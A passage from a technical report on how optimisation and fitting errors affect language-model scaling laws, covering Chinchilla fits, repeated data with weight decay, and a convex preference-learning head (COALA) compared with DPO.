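$L$ is the population risk that training reached, so every term depends on the training method, and the last two terms do not directly measure the gaps this report covers. The model-size term is closest to Bottou and Bousquet's approximation error, except that it also reflects how well training works at each size. The data term reflects both sampling and optimisation, because when a model sees each token once, less data also means fewer training steps. $E$ equals the entropy of text only if training would find the best possible predictor with unlimited parameters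 and data.

Xu and colleagues' results for 100 million tokens of web text show how large the optimisation part can be. After a single pass, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a loss of 5.30. With 16 passes and strong weight decay, the same architecture reached 3.34 on the same data. Fitting a data term to single-pass results would attribute this difference of almost 2 to a shortage of data, although better training on the same data removed it. The single-pass loss also rose with model size, from 4.87 at 72 million parameters to 5.30 at 1.4 billion, whereas the formula predicts a fall.

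### How uncertain the fits are

Fitting a scaling law is itself a non-convex problem, so the fit can have its own optimisation gap. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from the plots in the original Chinchilla paper and found that the published formula did not fit the data. The optimiser had stopped before converging, and rounding the constants added further bias. Confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but the original team had probably made fewer than 500. Since such intervals shrink with the square root of the number of runs, realistic ones would have been about 35 times wider.

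The choice of training runs can also leave the constants poorly determined. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, for example, then $D=20N$ and both error terms are power laws in $N$, so one cannot tell from the data which term belongs to model size. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), two choices of training runs on the same Wikipedia data gave values of $A$ of 4.3 million and 239. The predictions may differ less than these values suggest, because a larger $A$ can go with a larger exponent, but $A$ cannot be interpreted directly. The fitted $E$ also depends on the text, and was 1.86 for Wikipedia and 1.37 for the Cosmopedia data set.

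*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) fits the Chinchilla formula from 324 starting points. When it extends the formula to repeated data, two constants have no error bars because the data do not determine them separately. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) is a survey that refits scaling laws under different choices of formula, data range, starting values and optimiser. It adds that missing code and models have probably contributed to contradictory conclusions in the scaling-law literature.

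### Repeated text and stronger weight decay

Computing power is growing faster than the supply of text, so models will increasingly have to reuse their training data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss can go with 200 million tokens and unlimited computation. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, adding parameters or passes over the data eventually raised the loss on unseen text, and the lowest loss was 3.75. The largest models needed about 30 times as much weight decay. With this change, the loss fell steadily as models grew, and a fitted curve approaches 3.43 as the number of parameters goes to infinity.

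That limit applies to the training recipe, not to large networks in general. Averaging the outputs of three separately trained models with 300 million parameters each already gave a loss below 3.43. A larger network could contain the three models as parallel branches and compute the same average. Kim and colleagues estimate a limit of 3.17 by extrapolating both the size and the number of averaged models to infinity.

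One of their experiments gives a lower bound on an excess population risk. The best directly trained 300-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.57. They then generated text with an average of eight models and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original tokens. The new model's loss was 3.36. Since a network of this size can reach 3.36, the directly trained model has an excess risk of at least 0.21, leaving aside the penalty and the small error from measuring on a finite test set. The new model needed no additional human-written text, so a shortage of data alone does not explain this part of the excess.

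Xu and colleagues lowered the loss of strongly regularised models by adding a second prediction task in which random input tokens are hidden. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average loss over five random seeds fell from 3.347 to 3.317, so at least 0.03 of excess risk had remained despite the tuned weight decay.

Repeated data also break the additive form of the Chinchilla law. For any two amounts of data, the formula predicts the same difference in loss at every model size. Xu and colleagues found that the difference grows with size, because a small model cannot make full use of the extra text. They propose a formula in which the two terms interact,

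$$L(N,U)=E+\Bigl(\frac{A}{N^{\rho}}+\frac{B}{U^{\rho/(1+\alpha)}}\Bigr)^{\alpha/\rho},$$

where $U$ is the number of different tokens and $\rho$ controls how sharply the limiting factor changes from model size to data. It has five constants, as many as Chinchilla. After fitting both formulas to models trained on up to 300 million tokens, they predicted the losses at 400 million. The typical error was 0.006 for the new formula and 0.031 for Chinchilla.

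Even a good fit within this range constrains the irreducible loss only weakly. For infinitely large models, Xu and colleagues' fit becomes $0.306+2.249\,U^{-0.125}$, with $U$ in billions. Kim and colleagues' fits for three training recipes level off between 1.89 and 1.96. The two groups used different architectures and training schedules, but both trained on text from the same web collection. Their constants differ by about 1.6, which is too much to treat either as a measurement of the entropy of text. Both constants are extrapolated far beyond the data. With an exponent of 0.125, halving the distance to the limit takes $2^8=256$ times as much data, while Xu and colleagues varied the data by a factor of four. Kim and colleagues' exponents of about 0.235 imply a factor of 19, and their data span a factor of eight.

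### Convex training on top of a language model

Convex training can still be useful for a large model if it is applied to only a small part of the model. Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, use it to train language models on human preferences. Their method, COALA, leaves an existing language model's weights unchanged and adds a small two-layer ReLU network, called a head, that takes the model's internal features as input and learns to tell preferred responses from rejected ones.

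The first stage of training finds the head's weights by solving a sampled convex program with the squared loss. The second keeps the inner weights fixed and refits the outer weights to pairs of responses with a logistic loss. Both problems are convex, so a solver can approach the global optimum of each.

The guarantee covers only the head, for the features that the language model provides. The first stage is optimal for the sampled patterns, and the second is optimal for the inner weights from the first, but together they are not guaranteed to minimise the preference loss over all the head's weights. The second stage is ordinary logistic regression, so it would be convex for any fixed inner weights. Feng and Pilanci describe the error from sampling patterns as negligible and cite Kim and Pilanci's theorem, but that theorem assumes Gaussian inputs and allows a large factor between the two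 optimal values.

They compared COALA with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that updates the language model itself. For the eight-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1, they measured how often an AI judge preferred each method's responses to those of GPT-4, with a correction for length:

| Training data | COALA | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring conversations | 40.9% | 40.7% |
| Film reviews | 27.6% | 21.8% |
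| General instructions | 20.6% | 18.9% |

On the tutoring data, COALA used less than a fifth of the computation. In a blind survey, 107 people compared responses from COALA, DPO and two other methods. COALA's responses won 39.1% of the comparisons on tutoring data, and DPO's won 28.8%.

These results do not isolate the benefit of convexity. DPO and the other two methods in the comparison all update the language model, so COALA differs from them in both which weights it trains and how it trains them. Comparing COALA with an ordinary head trained by gradient descent on the same features would separate the two effects. Feng and Pilanci also acknowledge that a globally optimal head cannot make up for information missing from the features, for instance when preferences depend on fine differences in creative style.
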